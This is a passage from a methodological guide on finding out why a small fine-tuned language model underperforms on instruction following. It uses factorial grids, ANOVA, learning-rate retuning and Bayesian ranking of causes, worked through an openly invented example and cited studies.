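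One good small model is enough to refute a claim that models of its size can't reach a given score. If a team had concluded in 2025 that 4 billion parameters were too few to pass half of IFBench, this result would refute that conclusion. Failed small models can't prove such a claim, however many there are, because a better recipe might still work. A claimed size limit therefore applies only to a particular recipe.

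These are the developer's own figures. The 4-billion-parameter model generates reasoning before it answers by default, and a small model that answers without reasoning first might do much worse. IFBench had also been public since 2025, so Qwen could have trained the model on similar requirements. If it did, the scores are still evidence that a small model can learn those requirements, but weaker evidence that it can follow new ones.

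The same table shows that size can still matter within a generation. The IFEval score rises by less than 3 points from 4 to 397 billion parameters, while the IFBench score rises by 17. The IFEval gain is smaller partly because every model in the table already scores close to 90 on that test, which leaves little room for improvement. A developer who compares sizes on an easy test may wrongly conclude that size makes no difference.

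### One recipe on several base models

To remove differences in post-training, the developer can apply its own recipe to several base models of one family. It could use the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 9 billion parameters, which each have a separate base version according to Qwen's model cards. Every run should use the same examples, batch size, number of steps and prompt format, but each model size should have its own learning-rate sweep.

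The base models should come from one family because pretraining can matter more than parameter count. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 59.6% on grade-school mathematics, while the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model scored 2.2%. On the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, Qwen3 scored 52.8% and Gemma 3 scored 26.3%. These tests don't measure instruction following, but they show that a smaller base model can outperform a larger one from another family.

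Using models from one family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models of different sizes may still have had different pretraining budgets, as in Gemma 3. Base models can also differ by chance, and developers usually release only one pretraining run at each size.

In the invented example, the developer applies the recipe to a 3-billion-parameter base model from the same family. The pass rate is 46%, compared with 40% for the original model. If each figure comes from a single run, the 6-point difference could be noise, since two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 6.9 points one time in twenty. If both figures are averages over three seeds, and the larger model's scores vary between seeds as much as the smaller one's, the 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 10 points.

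So the larger model is probably better, but it closes only 6 points of the 15-point gap to a released model a third of its size. The differences in how the released model was pretrained and fine-tuned seem to matter more than tripling the number of parameters.

If each tripling of size added 6 points, the model would need about 16 billion parameters (two and a half triplings) to reach 55%. It would need about 5 billion if each tripling added 10 points, and nearly 4 trillion if each added 2. Two sizes are too few for a forecast, so it would be worth testing a third size before paying for a much larger model.

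At 3 points per quadrupling of the training data, the small model would need 320,000 examples to gain the same 6 points and reach 46%. If examples of that quality are expensive, the larger model may be cheaper, even though its size isn't the main cause of the gap.

The developer should also check which prompts the larger model newly passes. A 6-point gain means that it passes a net 30 more of the 500 prompts. The small model failed 190 of the prompts in all 16 attempts. If most of the newly passed prompts are among those 190, the larger model may have abilities that the small one lacks. If most are prompts that the small model sometimes passed, the larger model is mainly more reliable, and better fine-tuning of the small model might achieve the same result.

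### Going down a size

Applying the recipe to a smaller base model takes less compute and can show whether the recipe benefits from extra parameters. If a 0.5-billion-parameter model also scored 40%, the recipe would be making little use of the 1-billion-parameter model's extra parameters, and it would make sense to improve the recipe before trying a larger model. However, with three seeds at each size, equal averages would still be consistent with a true difference of up to 4 points.

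The Qwen3.5 results show how this test can mislead. On the science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model failed less than half as often as the 2-billion-parameter one, but the 0.8-billion-parameter model followed contrary instructions slightly more often than the 2-billion-parameter one. A developer who compared only the two smaller models could easily have concluded that size didn't matter. A skill may appear only above a certain size, or only with the training that a developer gives its larger models, so a larger model may do better even when a smaller one does no worse.

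If the smaller model instead did much worse, size would clearly matter in that range. But gains often shrink as models grow, so the developer would still need the 3-billion-parameter run to find out how much a larger model helps.

### When the training data suit only the larger model

The same training data may suit some model sizes better than others, so using it at every size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In 2023, researchers were already varying model size together with the amount of instruction data and how it was constructed, although their models had 7 to 33 billion parameters. More recent work on mathematics shows that the same data can help a larger model and harm small ones.

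In *MiCoTA*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on long worked solutions from a strong 32-billion-parameter teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student gained 2.1 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks, while the 3-billion-parameter student lost 7.4 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter student lost 9.0. The pattern was the same with a second strong teacher. On their own, these results look like evidence that the small models lacked the capacity to learn.

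Ding and colleagues reversed the losses by changing the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the strong teacher's solutions, then merged its weights from before and after that training. The merged model wrote solutions about half as long, which they used to train the small students.

| Training data | 1.5B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 30.3 | 39.4 | 45.9 |
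| Long solutions from the strong teacher | 21.3 | 31.9 | 40.5 |
| A mixture of long and short solutions | 32.5 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Shorter solutions from the merged model | 33.0 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

With the student fixed at 3 billion parameters, changing the training data moved its average score by more than 11 points. Most of this difference seems to come from the merging and the shorter solutions it produced, not from the smaller teacher. The student scored only 33.1 when it learned from the 14-billion-parameter model's unmerged solutions.

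The mixture in the third row comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which found that a 3-billion-parameter student did best on average when long solutions had a weight of 0.2 and shorter ones made up the rest. This mixture raised the student's scores on two mathematics tests by more than 8 points compared with training on long solutions alone. Mixing solutions from a large teacher with those from a small one also helped.

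The difference between the last two rows is much less certain than the loss in the second row. It is 1.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, and 1.2 of those points come from one more correct answer on each of two small benchmarks. Ding and colleagues also limited answers to 16,000 tokens, so some students may have lost points on problems they could have solved because the limit cut off their long solutions.

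The invented model's task is different because a 30-word summary doesn't need a long chain of reasoning. But if a frontier model wrote the 20,000 responses, many may be too elaborate for a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate, which could explain part of the 3-billion-parameter model's 6-point advantage. Retraining both models on simpler responses that still meet every requirement would show whether the advantage shrinks.

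## Varying several causes at once

When the invented developer changes one thing at a time, a larger model adds 6 points to the pass rate, more examples add 3 and more training steps add 1. Each figure measures the effect of one change while everything else keeps its original value. The same change can have a much larger or smaller effect in combination with another, so the developer can't conclude from these figures alone that increasing model size is the best choice or that longer training is pointless.

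### The full grid

The developer trains eight models, one for each combination of 1 or 3 billion parameters, 20,000 or 80,000 examples, and 600 or 2,400 steps. The developer then puts all eight through the same reinforcement learning stage and tests them with greedy decoding. The pass rates are invented.

| Examples | Steps | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 600 | 40% | 46% |
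| 20,000 | 2,400 | 41% | 47% |
| 80,000 | 600 | 43% | 49% |
| 80,000 | 2,400 | 50% | 60% |

With the changes to data and steps combined, the 1-billion-parameter model reaches 50%, compared with the 44% expected if their separate gains added up. With all three changes, the result is 60%, compared with an expected 50%.

Adding data and adding steps work better together because a 600-step run is too short to reach half of the 80,000 examples, while a 2,400-step run on the original 20,000 only repeats them. Only a run with both changes trains on all 80,000 examples, using each as often as the original run used each of its 20,000.

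A developer who kept only the best single change would have chosen the larger model and reached 46%. The small model scores higher than that when trained on more data for more steps, and it costs about a third as much to run. This combination closes 10 of the 15 points between the original model and the released one. In the nested-subset runs, more data appeared to close much less of the gap because all of those runs stopped at 600 steps.

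### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a factor is the average change it makes across all combinations of the other factors. The four models with 3 billion parameters average 50.5% and the four with 1 billion average 43.5%, so the main effect of size is 7 percentage points.

| Factor | Change in each of the four settings | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6, 6, 6, 10 | 7 |
| Data | 3, 9, 3, 13 | 7 |
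| Steps | 1, 7, 1, 11 | 5 |

The average for steps doesn't match any of the four changes behind it. Extra steps add 1 point with 20,000 examples and an average of 9 with 80,000. Half the difference between those two figures is the interaction of data with steps:

(9 − 1)/2 = 4.

Halving the difference puts interactions on the same scale as main effects. The other two interactions between pairs of factors are 1 point each, and so is the three-way interaction, which measures how much the data-and-steps interaction depends on model size.

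The grid is efficient because every run contributes to each of these estimates. A main effect compares the average of four runs with the average of four others, so with a seed standard deviation of 2.5 points its standard error is 2.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 1.8. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3.5. To match the grid's precision by changing one factor at a time, the developer would need four runs of the baseline and four of each change, for a total of 16 runs instead of 8, and still could not estimate the interaction.

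The 95% intervals are about 3.5 to 10.5 points for size and for data, 1.5 to 8.5 for steps, and 0.5 to 7.5 for the interaction. The interaction result needs some caution because the grid produces seven estimates. If none of the effects were real, there would be a 30% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. A threshold that allows for seven tests is about 4.8 points. The estimates for size and data are well above it, the estimate for steps is just above it, and the estimate for the interaction is below it. The developer had a good reason to expect the interaction, so it is probably real, but it needs a second run of each cell, which would reduce the standard error to 1.25 points and the threshold to 3.4.

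So all three factors very likely matter, but the grid can't show whether size or data matters more. It also can't show how much the reward model contributes, because all eight models had the same reinforcement learning stage.

### Running half of the grid

A full grid quickly becomes too large to run as more causes are added. Two versions of each of the seven causes listed at the start would give 2⁷, or 128, combinations. A half-size design uses half of these, chosen so that both versions of each cause appear equally often.

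In the three-factor example, the developer writes −1 for each original value and +1 for each new one, then runs only the four cells where the product of the three numbers is +1. These are the three cells with a single change (46%, 43% and 41%) and the cell with all three (60%). The estimated effect of size is now

(46 + 60)/2 − (43 + 41)/2 = 11.

The full grid gave 7. The extra 4 points come from the interaction between data and steps. In this half of the grid, the larger models have both of the other changes or neither, and the smaller models have exactly one. No calculation on these four scores can separate the effect of size from that interaction. The textbook chapter *Fractional Factorial Experiments* calls such effects aliased.

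The other four cells give a size effect of 7 − 4, or 3 points. Size therefore looks like the most important factor in one half of the grid and the least important in the other. A handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, lists running the other half as one way to separate aliased effects. Repeating the first four cells with new seeds would only make the misleading estimate of 11 points more precise.

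Half-size designs are safer with more factors. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the architecture and training method of a language model that uses about 51 million parameters per token, running 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. In this design, the effect of a single change is aliased only with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of two changes only with the interaction of the other three. Interactions among three or four factors are often small, but the 16 combinations aren't enough to confirm that here.

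One of the five changes, a gate on the model's attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, so a developer who ran only that test would probably have kept it. Across the 16 combinations, it raised the loss by an average of 0.0018, which is within the noise. Testing the gate alone was therefore misleading in the opposite direction from the invented example of data and steps.

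The second seeds also corrected the estimate of the noise. With one run per combination, Sengupta first used a standard method that assumes most effects are zero and treats their spread as noise. This gave a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020, while repeated runs gave 0.0036. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real, and it made the benefit of a fourth change and several small interactions indistinguishable from noise.

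### Retuning in each cell

Sengupta chose one learning rate for each of two optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, and didn't retune it for each architecture. The invented grid has the same weakness if every cell uses the original model's learning rate, because longer runs and larger models may need different rates. The results would then partly reflect how well that rate suits each new model.

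Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets gave better results. They pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version did better at one learning rate, but the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They argue that, for a fair comparison, each dataset should be tested at its own best settings.

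They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single update. The change in test loss is roughly

−ηa + η²b,

where η is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the training data push the model in the direction that helps on the test, and *b* measures the damage from overshooting. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 2, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, the first lowers the loss more (by 0.080 against 0.075). At 0.3, the second does (by 0.195 against 0.120).

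The hypothetical developer can try the same three learning rates in each of the eight cells, which takes 24 runs, and choose the best rate for each cell on the development prompts. As in the decoding sweep, the best score will tend to be too high, here by about 2.1 points if the three rates are equally good. Training each chosen setting once more with a new seed removes this bias and brings the total to 32 runs.

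A thorough search of learning rates and batch sizes takes many more runs. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) reports 935 usable runs for 29 combinations of model size and data, or about 32 per combination. This was practical because most of the models had no more than about 2 million parameters.

Tuning a small model and rescaling its settings for a larger one can take less compute than tuning the larger model directly. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) searched for the best learning rate and weight decay on a 150-million-parameter model. For a model whose layers were *m* times as wide, they divided the learning rate by *m* and multiplied the weight decay by *m*. At sizes up to 1.43 billion parameters, this gave a loss within 0.6% of the best found by a full search when they trained on two languages, and within 3.1% when they trained on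 one. They tested the rule in pretraining, so it may not work as well for fine-tuning released base models.

### Dividing the variance among the causes

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) measures the total variation in a grid's results by adding up the squared distance of every score from the overall average. It then divides that total among the factors and their interactions, giving each a percentage. Li and colleagues used ANOVA to compare the effects of prompt templates and decoding settings with the effect of model choice.

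In a grid of eight runs with two values per factor, each effect adds twice its square to the total sum of squares. Size and data add 98 each, steps 50, the interaction between data and steps 32, and the other three interactions 2 each, for a total of 284. So size and data each account for 35% of the variation between runs, steps for 18%, and the interaction between data and steps for 11%.

These percentages depend on the values that the developer chose to compare, so they aren't fixed properties of the model. Among the four cells with 600 steps, model size accounts for 80% of the variance and data for 20%. Among the four cells with 2,400 steps, size accounts for 34% and data for 64%.

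Jeha and colleagues show the same problem in real data. They wanted to know how best to pretrain an Arabic model with only 200 million tokens of Arabic text, and whether mixing in English helped more than tuning. Over about 1,000 pretraining runs, they varied the mix of languages, the learning rate and the weight decay. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance in the loss on Arabic text.

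| Source of variance | 380 million parameters | 600 million | 1.43 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mix | 30% | 41% | 1% |
| Learning rate | 54% | 27% | 6% |
| Weight decay | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Interactions of two factors | 15% | 29% | 50% |
| Three-way interaction and noise | 1% | 2% | 39% |

The data mix still mattered at the largest size, although the table can suggest otherwise. The 39% in the last row comes mostly from 5 of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which trained very badly. Without them, the figure falls to about 4%. When Jeha and colleagues treated learning rate and weight decay as one factor, the data mix accounted for 19% of the variance at the largest size over the whole grid, 89% among the settings closest to the best ones, and 24% among those closest to the settings carried over from the small model.

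They warn that the shares depend on the values included in the grid. They also trained only one model per combination, so the analysis can't separate the three-way interaction from noise. The size of the improvements is a better guide to what to do than these shares. At 1.43 billion parameters, adding English lowered the loss on Arabic by 12.9%, while tuning without English lowered it by 3.1%.

Poor training settings can also create interactions. In a separate grid of 175 Arabic-only runs at 150 million parameters, the amount of text accounted for 58% of the variance and its interaction with the learning rate for 37%. The interaction came mainly from the lowest learning rate, at which the model learned too little from the larger datasets. When Jeha and colleagues kept only the better settings, the amount of text accounted for about 95% of the variance. The hypothetical developer should therefore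 check whether the 4-point interaction remains after retuning the settings.

### Screening, then confirming

A large grid can identify promising changes, but the best result among many is usually partly due to luck. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in three phases in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*. They were studying how to show OpenAI's GPT-5 images of tissue slides that are too large for it to process whole. They varied the size, magnification and number of the image patches, and whether the model saw all the patches together or judged each one separately, with a majority vote combining the judgments.

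In the first phase, they tested all 72 combinations on 100 slides, 20 from each of five benchmarks. They used ANOVA only to rank the factors, because reusing the same slides breaks the test's assumption that the scores are independent. With so few slides and so many possible patterns, they carried forward only the largest effect that was consistent across benchmarks, an apparent benefit from showing the patches together.

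In the second phase, they repeated that comparison on all 934 questions with every other setting fixed. Showing the patches together improved the score on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 12.5 points. They then kept the patches together and ran the 36 combinations of the other three factors.

In the third phase, they compared the usual patch settings with one improved set, using two more models and 185 slides that had not been used to choose the improved set. On the new slides, the improved settings raised accuracy by 3.8 points for GPT-5, 7.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 23.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had gained 15.7 points on the earlier benchmark, which tested cancer-type classification. Luck in choosing the settings may not explain the whole difference, because the new slides posed a somewhat different task. GPT-5's gain on the new slides is about as large as its standard error, so they only weakly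 confirm the improvement for GPT-5, though they confirm it convincingly for Gemini.

The hypothetical developer can use the eight-cell grid for screening, then retrain two models: the original, and the small model with more data and more steps. It can train each with three new seeds and test them on prompts that it hasn't used to make any decision. If the 10-point gain appears again, the developer can repeat the comparison on a second base model of about the same size.

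### Whether cheap runs predict expensive ones

Developers often save compute by screening with shorter runs or smaller models, but short runs can mislead. In the invented grid, the extra 60,000 examples add 3 points at either model size after 600 steps, but after 2,400 steps they add 9 points to the small model and 13 to the large one. A developer who screened at 600 steps might never have tried the longer runs.

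Results from a smaller model can be misleading in the same way. At 150 million parameters, Jeha and colleagues found no benefit from mixing in English. The best mix contained 67% English at 380 million parameters and 90% at 1.43 billion, where the benefit was large. They also trained the larger models on more tokens in total, so model size may not be the only reason for the change. Although the finding about English didn't hold at the larger sizes, the learning rate and weight decay from the 150-million-parameter model still worked fairly well.

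Rankings of fine-tuning data seem to carry over better. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven ways of selecting training examples on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The rankings at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.82, calculated from the published positions. The same two methods were worst at both sizes, but the top two changed places. Testing on a small model may therefore be enough to rule out bad data, but not to pick the best.

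Wang and colleagues found a way to make small runs more reliable for comparing pretraining datasets. They ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter model, then compared the result with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models that they had tuned separately for each dataset. At a common learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. When they trained the small model at a rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. In the approximation given earlier, a very low rate makes the overshooting term negligible, so only the direction of the push matters. The method ranks datasets by loss, but a model trained at such a low rate may learn too little for its pass rate on instructions to differ between datasets. *Puro-2B (2026)* raises the related concern that undertrained small base models may be too weak to give stable results after fine-tuning.

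The ranking of training methods may change even more with size. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared several methods on Qwen2.5 models, using grade-school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4% and SimPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, scored 38.7%. At 7 billion, SFT scored 76.4% and SimPO 85.8%.

Xiaoyi Li attributes the reversal to size, but the training also differed. The smaller models had all their weights updated, while the 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found that the two methods scored nearly the same, both with SFT and with SimPO. But no 7-billion-parameter model had all its weights updated, so LoRA could still have an effect at that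 size that it lacks at 3 billion.

The study also used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited some methods better than others. Much of the apparent improvement from 3 to 7 billion parameters could come from better answer formatting. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict answer matching but 62.9% under more tolerant matching.

The hypothetical developer can check its short runs by including a few full-length ones from the start. If it screens eight data recipes at 600 steps, it can also train the best, the worst and one from the middle for 2,400 steps. If those three keep their order, the short runs are probably good enough to discard the weakest recipes. If the order changes, the choice of recipe interacts with training length, and the developer needs to do the rest of the screening with longer runs.

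## Ranking the explanations and choosing the next experiment

The hypothetical developer now has results that support some explanations more strongly than others. To choose the next experiment, it has to use all of these results to rank the possible causes, which requires defining what makes one cause the main one.

### What "the main cause" means

Here, the main cause is the one whose remedy would raise the pass rate most within stated limits. Suppose the developer can use 40 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and can't afford a model that costs more to run. In the invented grid, training on four times the data for four times the steps raised the pass rate by 10 points within those limits, so a shortage of data is the leading candidate. The extra steps count as part of the data remedy because the model needs them to train on the new examples.

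A developer with only one GPU-hour can't retrain the model but can switch to greedy decoding, which gains 2 points. If running costs don't matter, a larger model is also an option. A claim about the main cause is therefore incomplete without the development and running budgets.

People also use "cause" to mean a necessary cause, without which the failure wouldn't have happened. Suppose the 74-word summary would have stayed within the limit if either the model had been larger or its training examples had contained more word limits. Small size and missing examples are then both necessary causes, which gives the developer no reason to fix one before the other. In other cases no cause is necessary. For example, if the training examples teach long summaries and the program also misses the stop marker, the summary may still be too long after the developer fixes either fault alone.

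The developer also can't reliably divide the blame among the factors, because they interact and each one's share depends on the order in which they are added. In the grid, quadrupling the data alone gained 3 points, quadrupling the steps alone gained 1, and doing both gained 10. Data therefore get 30% of the credit if they are added first (3 of the 10 points) and 90% if they are added after the steps (the remaining 9), and neither order is more correct. Game theorists call the average of the two, 60%, the Shapley value, but it doesn't predict what any single change would achieve.

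When Potamitis and colleagues divided the variation in reasoning scores among its sources, they accounted for the benchmark, the system and the difficulty of each question before the number of tokens used, so that the effects of the first three wouldn't be attributed to token use. Token use then accounted for 5.7% of the variation among prompting methods. They chose this order to be cautious, and a different one could have produced a higher figure.

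### Writing the predictions down first

A result is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. All the explanations for the invented model's failures predict that a frontier model would score higher, so testing a frontier model wouldn't help to rank them.

It is easy to make almost any explanation fit a known result. If more data raises the pass rate, someone who blames model size can say that small models need more examples. If it doesn't, they can say that small models can't learn from the extra examples. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) argues that a theory compatible with every possible outcome predicts nothing. He tells a possibly apocryphal story about a chemist who explained to his class why a bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that it was actually shorter, the chemist explained that just as easily.

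In Platt's method, the researcher lists alternative explanations and designs an experiment in which each possible outcome would rule out at least one of them. After running it, the researcher repeats the process with more specific versions of the explanations that remain. Platt recommended writing the alternatives and experiments in a permanent notebook and asking, for any hypothesis, what experiment could disprove it. He took the idea of considering several hypotheses at once from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had warned that researchers become attached to a single explanation of their own.

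Platt believed that this method explained the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics. *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) objects that he never showed that successful sciences used it more often than other sciences did. He relied mostly on well-chosen examples, so his historical claim is weak, but a developer can still benefit from writing down predictions.

One of Platt's examples was whether the two strands of DNA separate when a cell divides. Either they do or they don't, so a clean experiment rules out one answer. A training run rarely rules out an explanation, because noise can hide a real gain or produce a false one. The developer therefore writes down probabilities. For each possible main cause, the table shows the probability that each experiment raises the pass rate by at least 5 points, using invented numbers.

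| Experiment | Size | Data | Training budget | Reward model | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Four times the steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Four times the data and steps | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3-billion-parameter base model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exact checker as the reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The 0.8 and 0.1 come from the noise between seeds, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of 3.5 points. If the true gain from fixing the main cause is about 8 points, the measured gain has a 0.80 probability of reaching 5 points, since noise would have to lower it by more than 3 to prevent that. If the change has no effect, noise produces a rise of at least 5 points with a probability of 0.08. The table rounds this up to 0.1 because most changes probably help a little.

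The other two values depend on judgment. The probability is 0.2 for model size because a model that is mainly too small may still gain about 2 points from more data. It is 0.4 for training budget because the combined run provides more updates but not more passes over each example, and the model may have needed either.

### Updating the probabilities

The developer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.2. After each result, it multiplies every explanation's probability by the probability of that result under the explanation, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. It begins with three results:

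- Greedy decoding gained 2 points, which counts as no rise.
- Four times the steps gained 1 point, which also counts as no rise.
- Four times the data and steps gained 10 points, which counts as a rise.

| Explanation | Start | After greedy decoding | After more steps | After more data and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Size | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reward model | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
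| Training budget | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Decoding | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If the data explanation is true, the three results have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.648. The products for size, the reward model, training budget and decoding are 0.162, 0.081, 0.072 and 0.018. The five products add up to 0.981, so the final probability for data is 0.648/0.981, or about 0.66. The starting probabilities cancel out because they are all equal.

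The likelihood ratio measures how much each result contributes. Greedy decoding produced no rise, which gave a ratio of 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, against decoding as the main cause. A rise would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1, in favour of decoding. The result for more data and steps favours data over size by only 4 to 1, and over training budget by 2 to 1. Training budget still ranks far behind because the earlier run with more steps was already evidence against it.

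"Data" is still a broad diagnosis, so the next step in Platt's method is to divide it into too few examples, poor responses and missing types of instruction. The repair experiment described earlier helps to separate these, because it should make little difference if the only problem is too few examples.

### Information per GPU-hour

The same table of predictions can help the developer decide which experiment to run first. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to measure how much an experiment would teach someone, given what they already believed. He derived the measure from the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy, is

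−Σ p log₂ p,

where *p* is the probability of each explanation. With five equally likely explanations, the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

The decoding test can have two outcomes. Before the test, the probability of a rise is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

A rise would increase the probability for decoding from 0.20 to 0.67 and reduce the entropy by 0.74 bits. No rise would reduce the entropy by only 0.13 bits. The expected information is the average of the two reductions, weighted by their probabilities:

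0.24 × 0.74 + 0.76 × 0.13 = 0.28 bits.

The same calculation for a test with four times the data and steps gives 0.23 bits. This test is less informative at the start because a rise would also be fairly likely if training budget were the main cause.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent formula that shows where the information comes from. For explanations *h* and results *r*, it is

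Σ P(h) P(r | h) log₂[P(r | h)/P(r)].

If a result has the same probability under every explanation, the ratio in brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If this is true of every possible result, the experiment provides no information. Ginebra (2007) makes the related point in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that measuring an experiment's information amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratios vary.

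None of these measures accounts for compute, so the developer divides each test's information by the GPU-hours it takes. If the decoding test takes 1 GPU-hour and the data test takes 40, the decoding test provides 0.28 bits per GPU-hour and the data test about 0.006. The decoding test should therefore come first, even though the two tests provide similar amounts of information. These figures understate its advantage, because it compares responses from the same weights and so isn't affected by differences between training seeds. With the standard error of 1.7 points from the earlier paired comparison, its expected information would be about 0.65 bits.

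The developer should recalculate after each result. Once greedy decoding and the extra steps have both failed to raise the score, the expected information from the data test increases from 0.23 to 0.29 bits. Rainforth and colleagues say that adapting this way usually works better than fixing every experiment in advance. They also warn that choosing the best single next experiment can be shortsighted, because it ignores how one experiment affects the value of later ones. For example, the developer would learn little from quadrupling the data at 600 steps if that were the only run, but needs it to find out whether the 10-point gain depended on the extra steps.

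Information per GPU-hour can also favour tests that take little compute but are no longer useful. After the first decoding test, the formula still gives a repeat 0.09 bits, because it treats the repeat as independent. But greedy decoding with the same model would produce nearly the same responses, so the developer would learn almost nothing.

Lindley designed his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), José Bernardo later justified it using decision theory, by treating the choice of which probabilities to report as a decision. The developer has a more practical decision to make. If it can't afford to run a 3-billion-parameter model, learning that size is the main cause may not change what it does next, even if the test provides many bits of information.

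### How the ranking can mislead

The final probability of 0.66 looks precise, but it depends on assumptions that the developer can check by changing them.

**The causes can overlap.** The 3-billion-parameter model scored 46%, 6 points more than the original, which counts as a rise. Adding this result to the other three reverses the ranking, putting size (0.61) ahead of data (0.31). The reversal comes from the 0.1s in the table's row for the larger model. The developer assumed that a larger model would gain almost nothing if something else were the main cause, but larger models usually do somewhat better whatever else is wrong. If the developer had expected a gain of about 5 points in any case, the 0.1s would have been 0.5, and the four results would give 0.60 for data and 0.24 for size.

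Barring ties, only one cause can be the main one, but several can contribute to the failures, and the probabilities in the table have to allow for this. If the developer changes them after seeing the result, the report should include both the original and revised probabilities, because the table was meant to prevent such changes.

**Many of the probabilities are guesses.** For the original three results, replacing each 0.1 with 0.3 lowers the probability for data from 0.66 to 0.53 and raises the reward model to 0.20, above size at 0.13. This change in order means little, because it happens only because the figure for size in the data test stayed at 0.2 while the figure for unrelated causes rose above it. If the figure for size is also raised to 0.3, size and the reward model tie at 0.19 and data falls to 0.50. Data remains the most probable explanation throughout, but the order of the others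 is too uncertain to guide spending.

**The five explanations omit two of the seven causes listed at the start**, the pretraining budget and the reinforcement learning settings. Suppose the developer adds pretraining with the same starting probability as the others. If more fine-tuning partly makes up for a weak base model, the data test might have a 0.4 chance of showing a rise when pretraining is the cause. With that figure, the probability for data falls to 0.50 and pretraining comes second at 0.25.

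The probabilities on the list always add up to 1, even when an explanation is missing, so the calculation doesn't reveal the omission. One warning would be a result that is improbable under every listed explanation, such as a large fall in the pass rate after adding good data. Rainforth and colleagues say that this approach can go seriously wrong when its model doesn't match reality, and that simpler rules of thumb may work better when no accurate model is available.

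**The same error can affect several results.** Multiplying the probabilities treats the results as independent, but the training experiments all use the same original model as their baseline. If that model scored 2.5 points below its recipe's average, every comparison would look 2.5 points better than it should. A change with no real effect would then have a 16% chance, instead of an 8% chance, of appearing to gain 5 points. Training the original recipe with more seeds would improve all the comparisons. A faulty requirement checker could also affect every result, and more seeds wouldn't reveal it.

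### The case for plain effect sizes

Counting every gain of 5 points or more as the same result also loses information. A measured gain of 5 points favours a true gain of 8 points over no gain by a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1, while a measured gain of 10 points favours it by about 50 to 1. The update uses 8 to 1 for both. It also counts a measured gain of 4.9 points as evidence against the cause, although that result slightly favours it.

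It is simpler to report the gain from each change, with an uncertainty interval, and the training time it required. The table does this for the invented example, with one training run per model. We assume that training time grows in proportion to the number of steps and model size.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2 | −1 to 5 | 1 GPU-hour |
| Four times the steps | 1 | −6 to 8 | 40 GPU-hours |
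| Four times the data and steps | 10 | 3 to 17 | 40 GPU-hours and 60,000 new examples |
| 3-billion-parameter base model | 6 | −1 to 13 | 30 GPU-hours and about three times the running cost |
| Exact checker as the reward | Not tested | | |

This table doesn't require starting probabilities or assume that only one cause is at work. It also measures the gain at a given cost, which is the quantity that defines the main cause. Readers with different budgets can draw their own conclusions from it. For example, someone who can't collect 60,000 examples might choose the larger model.

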